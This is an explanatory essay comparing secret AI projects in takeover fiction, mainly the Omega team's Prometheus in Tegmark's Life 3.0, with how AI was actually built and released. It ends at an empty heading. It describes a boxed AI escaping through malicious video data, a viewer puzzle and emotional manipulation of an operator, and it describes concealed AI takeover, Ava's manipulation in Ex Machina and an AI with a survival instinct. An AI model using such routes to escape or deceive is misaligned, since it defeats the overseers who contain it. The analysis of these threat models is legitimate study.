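# Secret AI projects in takeover fiction, and how AI was actually developed and released

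## What a secret AI project is, and how common it is in fiction

A secret AI project is an effort to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while hiding the project's existence or true aim from the public. Such projects are a familiar opening for stories about AI takeover, in which a machine, or the people who control it, ends up ruling everyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), for instance, opens with the Omega team, a group within a company, secretly building a machine with superhuman ability. Outsiders in such stories learn about the AI late, if at all.

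Most people first used capable AI on a website. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it would be free to use during a "research preview" and that the company wanted users' feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. Anyone with an OpenAI account could try it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, which also quoted OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman calling it an "early demo of what's possible."

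### In-house use, limited release and public release

An AI system can be less secret than the Omega team's without being open to everyone on a free website. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. In a limited release, the developer gives the model to selected outside organisations, such as a few business customers or testers, but not to the public. In a public release, anyone can get access by signing up, paying or downloading the model. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, mainly distinguishes internal from external deployment, and counts release to either private customers or the general public as external.

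Using a model in-house does not by itself make a project secret. Software companies routinely try their own tools before selling them, and a developer can announce a model and describe it in detail without releasing it. Stix and colleagues leave small, specialised systems out of their report because such systems seldom pose severe risks, and concentrate on the most advanced general ones (often called frontier models). They expect companies to use these models internally first, and some may never be used anywhere else. The version that staff use may also have different safeguards and permissions from the version that customers get, so someone who has used the public model may not know what the internal one can do. The International AI Safety Report said that "very little is publicly known" about how companies use their models internally.

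### Five things a developer can hide

Asking whether a project is secret or open combines at least five questions. A developer can answer some of them publicly and conceal the answers to the others.

- Does the project exist? In the film *Ex Machina* (2014) the search engine company Blue Book is a famous business, while its chief executive builds humanlike robots at a remote house without the public's knowledge.
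- Does a particular system exist? On 29 November 2022 OpenAI was a known developer with several published models. ChatGPT, one day from launch, was a name the public had not heard.
- How capable is the system? By 2022 Google had described its chatbot LaMDA in public, but few outsiders could use it. When the Google researcher Blake Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, a conclusion that The Decoder traces to Lemoine's own suggestive questions, most readers of the news had no way to check.
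- How did the developer make it? After the launch anybody could question ChatGPT, yet nobody outside could download its weights (the trained numbers that determine its answers) or go through its training data.
- What does the developer use it for? A model on public sale can also do work inside the company that customers never see. Stix and colleagues mention that AI systems generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Outsiders know this because Google chose to tell them.

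A project is secret if the people running it hide its existence or its purpose. Hiding only the method is much more common, since companies in many industries advertise a product without revealing how they make it. A known company with an undisclosed model falls somewhere between the two, and the word "secret" alone is least useful in that case.

A developer may also hide different things from the public, competitors, the government and its own staff. Organisations sometimes restrict knowledge of a project to a small group of insiders, called a silo. In *Ex Machina*, the programmer Caleb works for Blue Book but does not know what his employer is building until he signs a non-disclosure agreement.

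### Who builds the AI, and who knows

Stories written before 2022 have roughly four kinds of AI builder: a state project, a company team, a lone inventor, and a firm that sells AI to consumers. The table sorts some well-known examples by builder and by who knows about the AI early in the story.

| Story | Who builds the AI | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| *Metropolis* (film, 1927) | A lone inventor, Rotwang | Rotwang and the city's ruler |
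| *Blade Runner* (film, 1982) | A company, the Tyrell Corporation | Society at large |
| *Avogadro Corp* (novel, 2011) | A team at an internet company | Colleagues know the tool, but not a change its designer makes to it |
| *The Machine* (film, 2013) | Scientists working for the British military | People at an underground base |
| *Her* (film, 2013) | A software company | Anyone who buys it |
| *Ex Machina* (film, 2014) | A company's chief executive, working privately | The builder's household and one invited employee |
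| *Life 3.0* (book, 2017) | A group inside a company | The group |
| *Machines Like Me* (novel, 2019) | A manufacturer of artificial humans | Buyers and the public |

The state projects include the genre's two most famous machines, the defence computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and Skynet in the Terminator films. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* describes Skynet as a military system that becomes sentient.

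*Ex Machina*, written and directed by Alex Garland, is the clearest example of the isolated founder. Nathan Bateman, made rich by his company Blue Book, lives in a luxurious house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. His public company supports his secret project. *Who Makes AI?* (2023), a study of AI scientists in film by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, points out that his wealth pays for the private laboratory and that the company's illegal data scraping supplies the material he uses to program the robots. Caleb wins a week's visit in an office contest and is to judge whether a robot named Ava has real thought and consciousness, but Nathan tells him only part of the secret. Caleb finds out later that the silent servant Kyoko is also a robot, that Nathan held earlier robots captive, and that the real test was whether Ava could manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. Ava succeeds, kills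 Nathan with Kyoko's help, leaves Caleb locked in the house and flies out on the helicopter that had come for him. In the city she passes for human among people who have no reason to suspect that such a machine is possible.

In Spike Jonze's *Her*, a company sells its AI openly, but the AI's abilities still surprise the people who buy it. A lonely man called Theodore upgrades his computer's operating system to one with an artificial personality, which takes the name Samantha, and the two fall in love. Late in the film, he discovers that Samantha is talking with thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. *The dangers of AI*, a survey of AI on screen by the software vendor Digital Humans, recounts that the film ends with Samantha and all the other operating systems leaving for an existence beyond the physical world.

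*Her* is not a takeover story, and neither is Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, in which a man buys one of the first 25 artificial humans and ends up in a love triangle with it. But a takeover plot does not require a hidden laboratory. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a company sells household robots to the public in enormous numbers, and the central computer that controls them secretly decides to turn them against their owners, then does so.

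William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* comes closest to depicting a tool that a company switches on for its own use. The software improves the language of emails. Its designer, who fears that the company is about to cancel the project, adds a hidden instruction that works as a survival instinct and accidentally turns the program into an AI with motives of its own. Management knows that the project exists and what it is supposed to do. Unlike in Nathan's case, nobody sets out to conceal a powerful AI, because nobody, including the designer, knows that there is one. A rule requiring the company to disclose everything it knew would therefore not have revealed it.

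The four settings overlap. Nathan is both a lone inventor and the head of a large company, as is Tony Stark in *Iron Man* (2008). Research can also start in the open and become secret halfway through a story. In *Transcendence* (2014), the AI researcher Will Caster lectures to large audiences and appears in magazines, but his wife and a friend upload his mind to a computer in private.

### What researchers have counted

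Cave and colleagues looked at 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned large sums or won prizes, and found AI in 142 of them. Of those, 86 showed or referred to the AI's makers, 116 in total. The researchers were studying gender (nine of the 116 makers were female), but they also recorded where the makers worked. A corporation made the AI in 32 films, 37% of the 86, and in ten of these no individual scientist was in charge. Military organisations made it in ten films. If both figures refer to the same 86 films, at least 44, a little over half, had some other kind of maker. The researchers also coded 38 of the makers as geniuses and 14 as child prodigies or similarly precocious.

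On these figures, companies outnumber the military as the setting for AI by about three to one. The figures don't measure secrecy, however, because classifying an AI's maker as a "corporation" or a "genius" doesn't show whether other people know about the AI. Corporate makers can be as different as the Tyrell Corporation in *Blade Runner*, whose humanlike "replicants" are a known industrial product, and the company in *The Emoji Movie*, whose boss is an emoji.

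*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on written fiction. The researchers worked with experts from a Japanese association of science fiction writers to select 115 fictional AIs, 93 of which first appeared in novels, and recorded 20 factors for each. One factor, "Maker", was the number of people or organisations involved in creating the AI. This is the nearest thing in the literature to a count of team size, but after discussion the researchers decided that it did not suit a single numerical scale. In their analysis, which was only preliminary, the number of makers had no bearing on how intelligent or how human an AI seemed.

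Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, studied 113 films from the Internet Movie Database. They recorded 11 facts about each film's production, such as the director, the budget and the box office takings. They then ran 565 pages of plot synopses through a program that sorted passages into six classes by the words that tend to occur together. The class they labelled "institution" has "government", "military", "president", "soviet" and "project" among its typical words, and includes *Colossus* and *WarGames* (1983), a film about an army supercomputer. It was the smallest class, with about 8% of the classified passages. That fits the low military count from Cave and colleagues, though the 8% is a share of text rather than of films. Peiro and colleagues don't list "secret" or "hidden" as typical of any class, but this is weak evidence at best that secrecy is uncommon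 in these films, since a synopsis can describe a locked laboratory without using either word.

None of the three studies recorded whether the public in the story knows about the AI. The share of AI stories that begin with a secret project is therefore unknown, and no estimate more precise than "many" is justified. Counting them would also be difficult, because it would require deciding whether *Avogadro Corp*, in which the tool is familiar but its instruction is unknown, counts as secret or open, and whether *Transcendence* changes category partway through.

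### Why scoring fiction needs care

Writers produce science fiction mainly to entertain, as Osawa and colleagues point out, so marking these plots right or wrong against events since 2022 can mistake them for predictions. Osawa and colleagues instead treat science fiction as a guide to how the public imagines AI. People often judge it by whether it came true. On the day ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote that science fiction had been right about talking to computers in ordinary language. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why AI stories are more about humans than about machines* counts flying cars against Philip K. Dick, whose novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* was the basis for *Blade Runner*. But the flying cars are background in a book about telling people from androids, and Dick probably didn't mean them as a forecast.

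Secrecy in particular helps a story whether or not it is realistic. It gives the hero something to discover. It also explains why no government, competitor or journalist has reacted to such an important invention, so the author can set the story in the reader's own world. Secrecy can also save money. Garland wanted to keep the budget of *Ex Machina* as small as possible, and a plot that confines a handful of characters to one isolated house suits a $15 million film. A story about an open release, with millions of users and a dozen rival companies, would have needed a much bigger cast.

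The hidden laboratory is also much older than the computer. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, reviews earlier research on the stereotype of the "mad scientist", who works alone in an isolated laboratory on secret and perhaps dangerous experiments. The stereotype dates back to medieval images of the alchemist. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*, on the public image of neuroscience, places Rotwang of *Metropolis* in the same tradition. A writer who puts an AI in a locked basement may have taken the setting from the genre without considering how people would build such a machine.

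It is fairer to test Hertling's and Tegmark's assumptions against what actually happened than Garland's. Hertling was a working programmer who gave *Avogadro Corp* the subtitle *The Singularity Is Closer Than It Appears* and sent the book to engineers and investors rather than the usual science fiction reviewers. Tegmark wrote the Omega story for a non-fiction book about the future of AI. It is fairer still to test each assumption separately, because a story can be wrong about who builds the AI but right about how little outsiders understand of it.

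The historical record is also biased, because a secret project enters it only when somebody talks, publishes or gets caught. The projects available for comparison are therefore the ones that failed to stay hidden or whose builders no longer wanted to hide them. The public launch of ChatGPT shows that advanced AI can be released openly, but it doesn't rule out that somebody was building something else in private.

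## How the Omega team in Life 3.0 stays hidden

The Omega team's colleagues know that it exists and roughly what it is trying to do. In Tegmark (2017), the team works inside a company that makes its money from specialised AI products. The chief executive has always dreamed of building general AI, which could learn any task a person can do, and has handpicked the Omegas to work on it. Other employees are fond of the Omegas for the prestige their research brings and the better algorithms they sometimes pass on, and assume the team is decades from success.

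The Omegas have deliberately encouraged this image of harmless dreamers, but they have nearly finished their AI, nicknamed Prometheus, and intend to use it to take over the world. The chief executive has warned them that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. They go ahead because they believe that someone less idealistic will otherwise get there first. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. The project counts as secret because the team hides its aim, even though everyone at the company has heard of the team.

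### One weekend in a locked room

Prometheus lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, because the Omegas have concentrated on making it good at programming AI systems. They are following an argument the British mathematician Irving Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than any person, and that machine could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." The Omegas expect that once Prometheus can do AI research by itself, it will soon teach itself everything else.

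The Omegas start at 9 a.m. on a Friday, having told their families and friends that they are on a corporate retreat. Prometheus runs on computers in an access-controlled room with no internet connection, and learns from a stored copy of much of the web. At first it is slightly worse than the Omegas at programming AI, but it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish an energy drink. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once. By 2 p.m. its fifth version has far exceeded the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall the tenth is ready to earn money.

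This speed helps to keep the secret, because outsiders have only a weekend to discover the AI before it can pay for itself. The preparations take months, during which the Omegas open thousands of online accounts under false names and set up shell companies to conceal who owns what. They also need a lot of computers. In a later chapter Tegmark explains that the explosion is so fast because the team has made up for poor software with vast amounts of hardware, so Prometheus can keep improving by rewriting its own programs without waiting for new machines. Most organisations would find a cluster of that size hard to explain, but it looks like ordinary equipment in an AI company, and the chief executive is in on the plan.

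### Turning a small stake into $1 million a day

The Omegas don't want to keep asking the chief financial officer for cash, so they begin by earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay anonymous workers to do small jobs, such as transcribing a recording or describing a web page. Prometheus can do about half of the job categories acceptably well. For each category it writes a small program that does only that job, and the Omegas run copies of the program on computers rented from Amazon's cloud service. Every dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars, usually after about eight hours, and they spend the money on renting more computers.

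Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold a day, so $1 million would become $512 million in three days. The hourly growth is about 9%, which Tegmark contrasts with an investor who is pleased with 9% a year. The Omegas soon start to run out of jobs, and they hold their income at about $1 million a day to avoid attention.

Tegmark doesn't give the starting stake, but it can be estimated from the timetable. By Sunday night the team has spent most of that day's $1 million profit on its first film. If the Omegas rented their first computers at 8 p.m. on Friday and their money doubled every eight hours until 8 p.m. on Sunday, it doubled six times. A stake of S would have grown to 8S after one day and 64S after two, for a second-day profit of 56S. Setting 56S equal to $1 million gives a stake of about $18,000.

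The real figure should be higher, because the team had to pay for the film before watching it on Sunday night, and under these assumptions more than half of the day's profit arrives only at 8 p.m. If the team had instead reached its ceiling by Saturday evening and then earned a steady $1 million over the next 24 hours, it would have needed about $333,000 of computer time for each eight-hour cycle. Three doublings earlier, on Friday evening, it would have needed about $42,000. A group of well-paid researchers could raise either sum from their savings.

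The ceiling of $1 million a day is harder to believe. Inverse's *How Many Full Time Mechanical Turks Are There* combined a researcher's data with a workers' forum's view that nobody earned more than about $20,000 a year on the site, and concluded that at most 7,500 people could be working there full time. Those figures imply total earnings of at most about $150 million a year, or $410,000 a day. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the Omegas' supposedly discreet income was more than twice what all the human workers earned together, even though the Omegas could do only half of the job categories.

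The individual accounts would have looked odd too. To keep each fictitious worker's earnings below $20,000 a year, the Omegas would have needed about 18,000 workers, all earning every day. The site also had few customers. Pew Research Center found that 294 customers posted jobs there over five days in December 2015. If the Omegas earned $1 million a day, each customer would have paid them an average of $17,000 over those five days.

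Amazon was in the best position to notice, since it rented out the computers and ran the site that paid for their work. Human workers might have noticed too, when the jobs they depended on disappeared. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* now include sections on tax information and identity verification for workers in the United States and abroad, so an invented worker might need convincing papers as well as a name. A lower limit on earnings would make this part of the story more plausible. At $100,000 a day, about a quarter of the estimated market, the Omegas could still have paid for their first film in ten days.

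Tegmark's other assumption, that customers wouldn't notice an AI doing the work, has held up better. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study in which researchers in Switzerland found that as many as 46% of the site's workers did their jobs with the help of AI models. The workers, rather than a secret project, introduced the AI.

### Why the business has to be films

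The Omegas' piecework is close to its limit, so they need another way to make money. They consider the stock market, but new rules on derivatives have narrowed their options, and they expect to make more from their own products than from investing in other people's companies. Prometheus could hack into companies for inside information, but that might attract attention.

Computer games look much better. The Omegas believe that Prometheus could design a hit in 24 hours using $1 million of rented computing, and that the game could bring in $250 million in its first week. Their money would double about eight times in eight days, growing about 3% an hour. By producing more games every day, they expect to reach $10 billion soon.

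A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it. The Omegas don't know how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they keep it off the internet and let it send messages and documents only to a computer they control. On the rented computers, each program Prometheus writes runs inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate, very simple computer. The Omegas call theirs Pandora's Box. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The Omegas then wipe the box's memory and reinstall the program from scratch, so that it can't learn from one job to the next.

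A modern game won't work inside Pandora's Box, because it needs full use of the player's hardware. A skilled player might also take the game apart, find the box and wonder what it was for, which could expose the project. The Omegas also rule out most other software, giving up a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Omegas need to stay secret and keep Prometheus contained, so they look for a product that is valuable, purely digital and easy for people to understand. A film seems to qualify, because customers watch it without running any code Prometheus wrote. The Omegas choose animation so that nobody asks who the actors are. Within weeks Prometheus can simulate actors who look entirely real, but the team holds this ability back for the same reason.

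Films are less safe than the Omegas think. Later in the book, Tegmark describes how hackers have hidden oversized pieces of data in video files. The data spills into the memory that holds the video player and changes what the player does. Prometheus could use this trick to escape through a customer's computer. In another version, it hides a puzzle in a film's dialogue, and a viewer who solves it for prize money unknowingly runs the program that sets Prometheus free. Once out, Prometheus starts selling the computer games that the Omegas were afraid to sell.

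### An invented film industry

The Omegas watch Prometheus's first film, a comedy in the style of *Frozen*, on Sunday night. The following Friday they open a streaming site with three animated series. The first episode of each is free and the rest cost 49 cents each. According to the cover story, the site buys most of its material from independent producers in poorer parts of the world. The Omegas place these invented suppliers in cities such as Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Russia, where few journalists are likely to go. The people they hire there do only marketing and administration, and tell anyone who asks that the production team works somewhere else and isn't giving interviews.

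Tegmark has the company taking in $10 million a day within a month of its launch. It overtakes Netflix after two months, and after three it is earning more than $100 million a day. A tenfold rise in two months means doubling about every 18 days, more than 50 times slower than on Mechanical Turk, but the film market is far larger. At 49 cents an episode, $100 million a day is about 200 million paid viewings. (Real AI companies later earned large sums by selling access to the AI itself, which the Omegas never do.)

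No company could grow this fast without competitors looking into it. The site adds dozens of series in its first month. The characters' mouths match the words in every language, and characters speaking Italian even use Italian hand gestures. A rival studio trying to hire away the animators would have discovered that there were none. Some people in the story guess that the company has a powerful AI. The Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign, run by spokespeople in a new Manhattan office, and hire real screenwriters as decoys. Tegmark calls the campaign only "fairly successful", so the secret depends on people finding the truth harder to believe than the cover story.

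### From data centres to a world government

The Omegas worry that renting so much computing will attract suspicion, so they build their own large computer facilities and tell local people that these are "green data centers." The staff believe they are running an ordinary cloud business whose sales team works remotely.

Prometheus then works out how to make better computers. The Omegas won't let it control robot factories, so they hire many leading scientists and engineers at several sites and give them reports that Prometheus has written. Each site believes that researchers at the other sites wrote them. This may be the most fragile deception in the story, because two scientists from different sites could expose it by comparing notes. Within two years the engineers are making far better hardware than anyone else. The Omegas keep all of it for Prometheus, and Tegmark doesn't say what the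 engineers think about it never going on sale.

Many new companies do sell or announce the Omegas' other inventions. The Omegas own these companies through chains of intermediaries set up by a team of lawyers. A South Korean firm sells a battery that holds twice the energy of a laptop battery in half the mass, and a German one announces a wire that carries electricity without resistance at room temperature. Few of the companies sell shares to the public. Officially, this is because shareholders would object to their heavy spending on community projects, but staying private also lets them avoid the disclosures that stock exchanges require.

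The Omegas take over through politics. Within a year of Prometheus's launch, they add free news channels without advertisements. At first the channels only try to win viewers' trust, but about two years after the launch the Omegas start using them to persuade. In divided countries they run a separate channel for each side, and the channels appear to have different owners. Commentators notice a gentle push towards the political centre and growing support for an agenda that includes tax cuts, smaller armies and open borders. Investment firms notice that their trading programs have stopped beating the market. Parties that support the agenda win election after election, and a charity backed by the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of governments. By then many people see that the world is changing strangely fast, but nobody traces the changes to a single owner.

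### What each device hides

The Omegas at some point hide all five things a developer can hide, from the project's existence to the system's purpose, though they hide different things from different people.

| Device | Who is misled | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation as dreamers | Colleagues | How capable the system is |
| The "corporate retreat" | Families and friends | That the system exists |
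| Thousands of fictitious workers | Amazon and its customers | That the system exists, and what it is for |
| Shell companies and invented film suppliers | Viewers and journalists | That the project exists, and what the system is for |
| Cartoons instead of lifelike actors | Viewers and competitors | How capable the system is |
| Screenwriters hired as decoys | The press and other staff | What the system is for |
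| "Green data centers" | Builders, operators and neighbours | What the system is for |
| Research reports credited to other sites | Scientists and engineers | That the system exists, and what it is for |
| Better hardware kept off the market | Competitors | How the team makes the system so capable |
| Chains of owners and patent proxies | Governments and the public | That the project exists |

The Omegas protect their methods only by withholding hardware, whereas an ordinary company usually guards its methods more closely than anything else. They have little need to protect the rest, since hardly anyone outside the team knows there is a method to steal. They put far more effort into giving each product a believable human origin.

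Several of the team's ways of hiding also depend on people who must know part of the truth. The lawyers know that one group owns companies that appear to be unrelated, and the marketing staff in Yakutsk have never met a film-maker. Tegmark never says how many Omegas there are, but each new business adds people who know part of the secret.

### What Tegmark meant the story to do

Tegmark said in an interview about *Life 3.0* on Ask A Biologist, an Arizona State University podcast, that he wrote the Omega story because people are too fixated on robots. He wanted to show that intelligence gives enormous power even without a robotic body. He left out an ending so that readers would think about how the story might end and whether they would want it to happen.

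Tegmark wrote the story before the rest of the book and meant it for chapter 4, where he points out flaws in the Omegas' plan. His editor suggested moving it to the front, so readers encounter the plan three chapters before its problems. The magazine version, *The Last Invention of Man* in Nautilus, includes Tegmark's closing questions but not his criticisms.

In chapter 4, Tegmark says he chose a fast and dramatic scenario because it is worth preparing for unless people can convince themselves it is extremely unlikely. He doesn't claim it is the most likely outcome. In a footnote, he explains that he assumed the economy and technology of the time for simplicity, although most researchers guessed human-level AI was at least decades away. He thought the plan would become easier as more services went online and sellers asked fewer questions.

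Tegmark also doubts that the secret would last. He writes that government surveillance was already good enough in 2017 to make a project of this size hard to hide, and he imagines armed federal agents storming the company's headquarters and seizing Prometheus. The agents might really work for a foreign state or a competitor. Prometheus might also escape. In one version, it imitates the dead wife of a junior Omega who works night shifts alone, and persuades him to keep their meetings secret from the team and connect her old laptop. New Left Review wrote that Tegmark "insists" Prometheus would get loose sooner or later, but he says only that it would probably try and that the Omegas might fail to stop it.

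The AI consultant Alan D. Thompson (2023) reissued much of the story in *AGI achieved internally*, replacing the Omegas with OpenAI or Google DeepMind and Prometheus with a future GPT-7 or Gemini 5. His version keeps the main assumption that one team gets far ahead while no one else makes progress. The economist Robin Hanson has criticised the book for this assumption, and Tegmark treats it as an open question.

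If progress took decades, he writes, other companies would have time to catch up, and several would have software that could do Mechanical Turk jobs. Competition would push the price of those jobs down to almost nothing. The same would happen to films and everything else the Omegas sell, because their profits depend on a monopoly. Power would then probably be spread among many companies and countries.

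Tegmark also describes a scenario in which the AI becomes famous before it becomes dangerous. If the first human-level AI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, it would make headlines, but its developers wouldn't use it to improve itself, because human programmers would be far cheaper. An intelligence explosion could begin only after people had cut the cost step by step, to $100,000 an hour, then $10,000, and eventually below a programmer's wage.

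## Whether a small hidden team could build advanced AI

The Omegas have to be few enough to keep a secret, yet in one weekend they get so far ahead that nobody can catch them. The argument that this is possible is much older than *Life 3.0*. If intelligence rests on a few ideas that nobody has yet put together, a small team might find them without a large budget. If their program also ran on ordinary computers, they wouldn't need to raise money or build anything outsiders would notice. And if each improvement made the next one easier, they could go from an unremarkable program to one that outperforms the world's best researchers before anyone had a reason to look.

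Each of these claims could be wrong while the others are right. Intelligence might be simple to describe but take thousands of people to discover, or a small team might work out how to build it but need a power station to run it.

### From Good's machine to a basement

Irving Good's 1965 argument covers only the last step, in which machines design better machines. It applies equally to a lone inventor, a large company or a whole industry.

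The idea of a small team comes more from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who debated the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges ("foom" is their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability). In 2011 Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement," a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a team much like those trying to build AI at the time adds some deep new insights to what other scientists have published, and works in its basement until the AI can reprogram itself.

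Yudkowsky guessed that the team would need about ten more insights, each as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. He gave biological reasons for such a small number. He said that human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of data, at least 90% of it junk, and that the rest has to describe the whole body as well as the brain. He also noted that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but do no science, so a modest change in design had apparently made an enormous difference in ability.

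Hanson thought that design mattered much less than accumulated knowledge. In 2008 he imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making tools. It sells little more than a few minor patents and keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter most industries and undercut everyone. The Omegas' business plan, published nine years later, is similar.

Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team had a long head start in one of the century's most important technologies, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need "thousands of small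 insights" from a large community of builders and users.

In person, Hanson compared the basement team to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on an island with a handful of helpers. He also asked the audience to imagine a better-planned New York built in the desert. Few people would move there, he said, because New York's strength comes from everything already in it. He argued that a mind's strength also comes from what it already contains, so an AI that had to rediscover the world from a basement would stay far behind. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could cheat and download what people know from the internet.

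Each man could now cite chatbots in support of his view. Developers make them with a learning method that is fairly short to describe, but the method produces little of use until it has been applied to an immense amount of human writing.

Hanson accepted that a sudden jump could put one team far ahead, and he said the basement scenario had a small chance of happening and was worth somebody's time. He also wrote that the best product leads by more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and by less when competitors can find out what the others are doing. The basement team therefore needs secrecy to win as well as to avoid being stopped.

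The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument about speed into a rough formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress can be fast because the system is easy to improve, which would suit a small team, or because somebody puts enormous effort into improving a difficult one, which would suit a rich company or a state.

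Bostrom expected that if governments saw an intelligence explosion coming, they would watch the relevant researchers and take over any project that got close. He also thought a team could use an ordinary software business as a front. Only a careful reading would reveal the code's purpose, and a government would have enough skilled people to check only a few suspects.

### Hanson's objection to Tegmark

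Hanson returned to the subject in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017), his review of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. He expected a 350-page book to argue in detail that one small team might find a simple, general way to improve intelligence, and keep it secret, while no other team came close, but found that Tegmark suspected such designs existed and advised sceptics to be humble.

Hanson wrote that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually been only a little ahead. Tegmark himself described progress in AI up to then as fairly steady. Hanson granted that a team with a fast enough way to grow would stay in front, but this is weak evidence of how likely any team is to find one. The nearest precedent he could think of was when humans learned to talk, reason and copy one another, and they took roughly a million years to dominate the planet.

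He also doubted that an AI built to program AI could then learn every other trade from modest amounts of data. Human students mostly learn particular skills, and they struggle to apply what a lecture taught to a slightly different exam question a month later.

Leads in AI have mostly been short, as Hanson expected. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They can train their models on the answers of American models, use methods that others have already shown to work, and read researchers' blogs. Some ideas also spread from parties in San Francisco. The commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put his company's lead at several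 months.

But six months would be plenty for a team as fast as the Omegas, and progress at real companies has been speeding up. In November 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also found that AI could not yet do by itself what Prometheus had to do, which was to make the most important contributions to training a model.

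### From chips to megawatts

The Omegas disguise their data centres as an environmentally friendly cloud business. How much a real team would have to disguise depends on how much computing work, or compute, its AI needs. Researchers measure compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and some lawmakers have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the largest training runs.

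Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that, 100,000 chips together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

A server with eight of these chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the 100,000 chips need about 128 megawatts. Cooling and other losses add another 20%, bringing the total to 153 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 125,000 American homes.

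A site like this would be very hard to hide. Satellite pictures show the halls, electrical substation and cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate the power supply. Applications to connect to the grid and permits for backup generators can put a figure in megawatts on the public record. Only a few companies sell chips of this kind, and their accounts show roughly how many they sell, even when they don't name the buyers. Epoch AI, the research group behind the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, keeps public databases of AI data centres and chip ownership.

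A team could attract much less attention by using fewer chips for longer. The costs below are based on renting each chip for $2 an hour.

| Training run | H100 chips | Time | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in a hurry | 100,000 | 29 days | 153 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10²⁶ operations over a year | 8,000 | 1 year | 12 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10²⁵ operations over a year | 800 | 1 year | 1.2 megawatts | $14 million |

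Twelve megawatts is an ordinary size for a commercial data centre, and 1.2 megawatts could be a few rows of machines in someone else's. Many companies and some individuals could afford the prices, which are also consistent with one of the few costs a developer has disclosed. According to a remark reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶-operation model. At $2 an hour, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

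The companies operate on a far larger scale than one training run requires. The German investor article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) cites Anthropic's prospectus for revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a net loss of $23.3 billion and commitments to buy about $895 billion of compute. A forum post on *model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses that OpenAI might have more than 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026, enough to power about 2.6 million H100s by the same calculation.

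A secret project would have no customers, so it wouldn't need the computers that serve them. It would still need computers for research, which may take the larger share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose what they use their compute for and let an independent auditor check. Its sample disclosure gives 64% to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. If real companies divide their compute similarly, the price of the final training run excludes most of the cost of learning how to do one.

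The number of people involved has grown similarly. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, had 31 authors, and the leading developers now employ thousands of people, including sales and support staff. Yudkowsky was right that a handful of people could have an idea this important. But those eight worked at Google, which let them publish it. Turning the idea into a capable product took several more years and many more people.

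### What the buildings don't reveal

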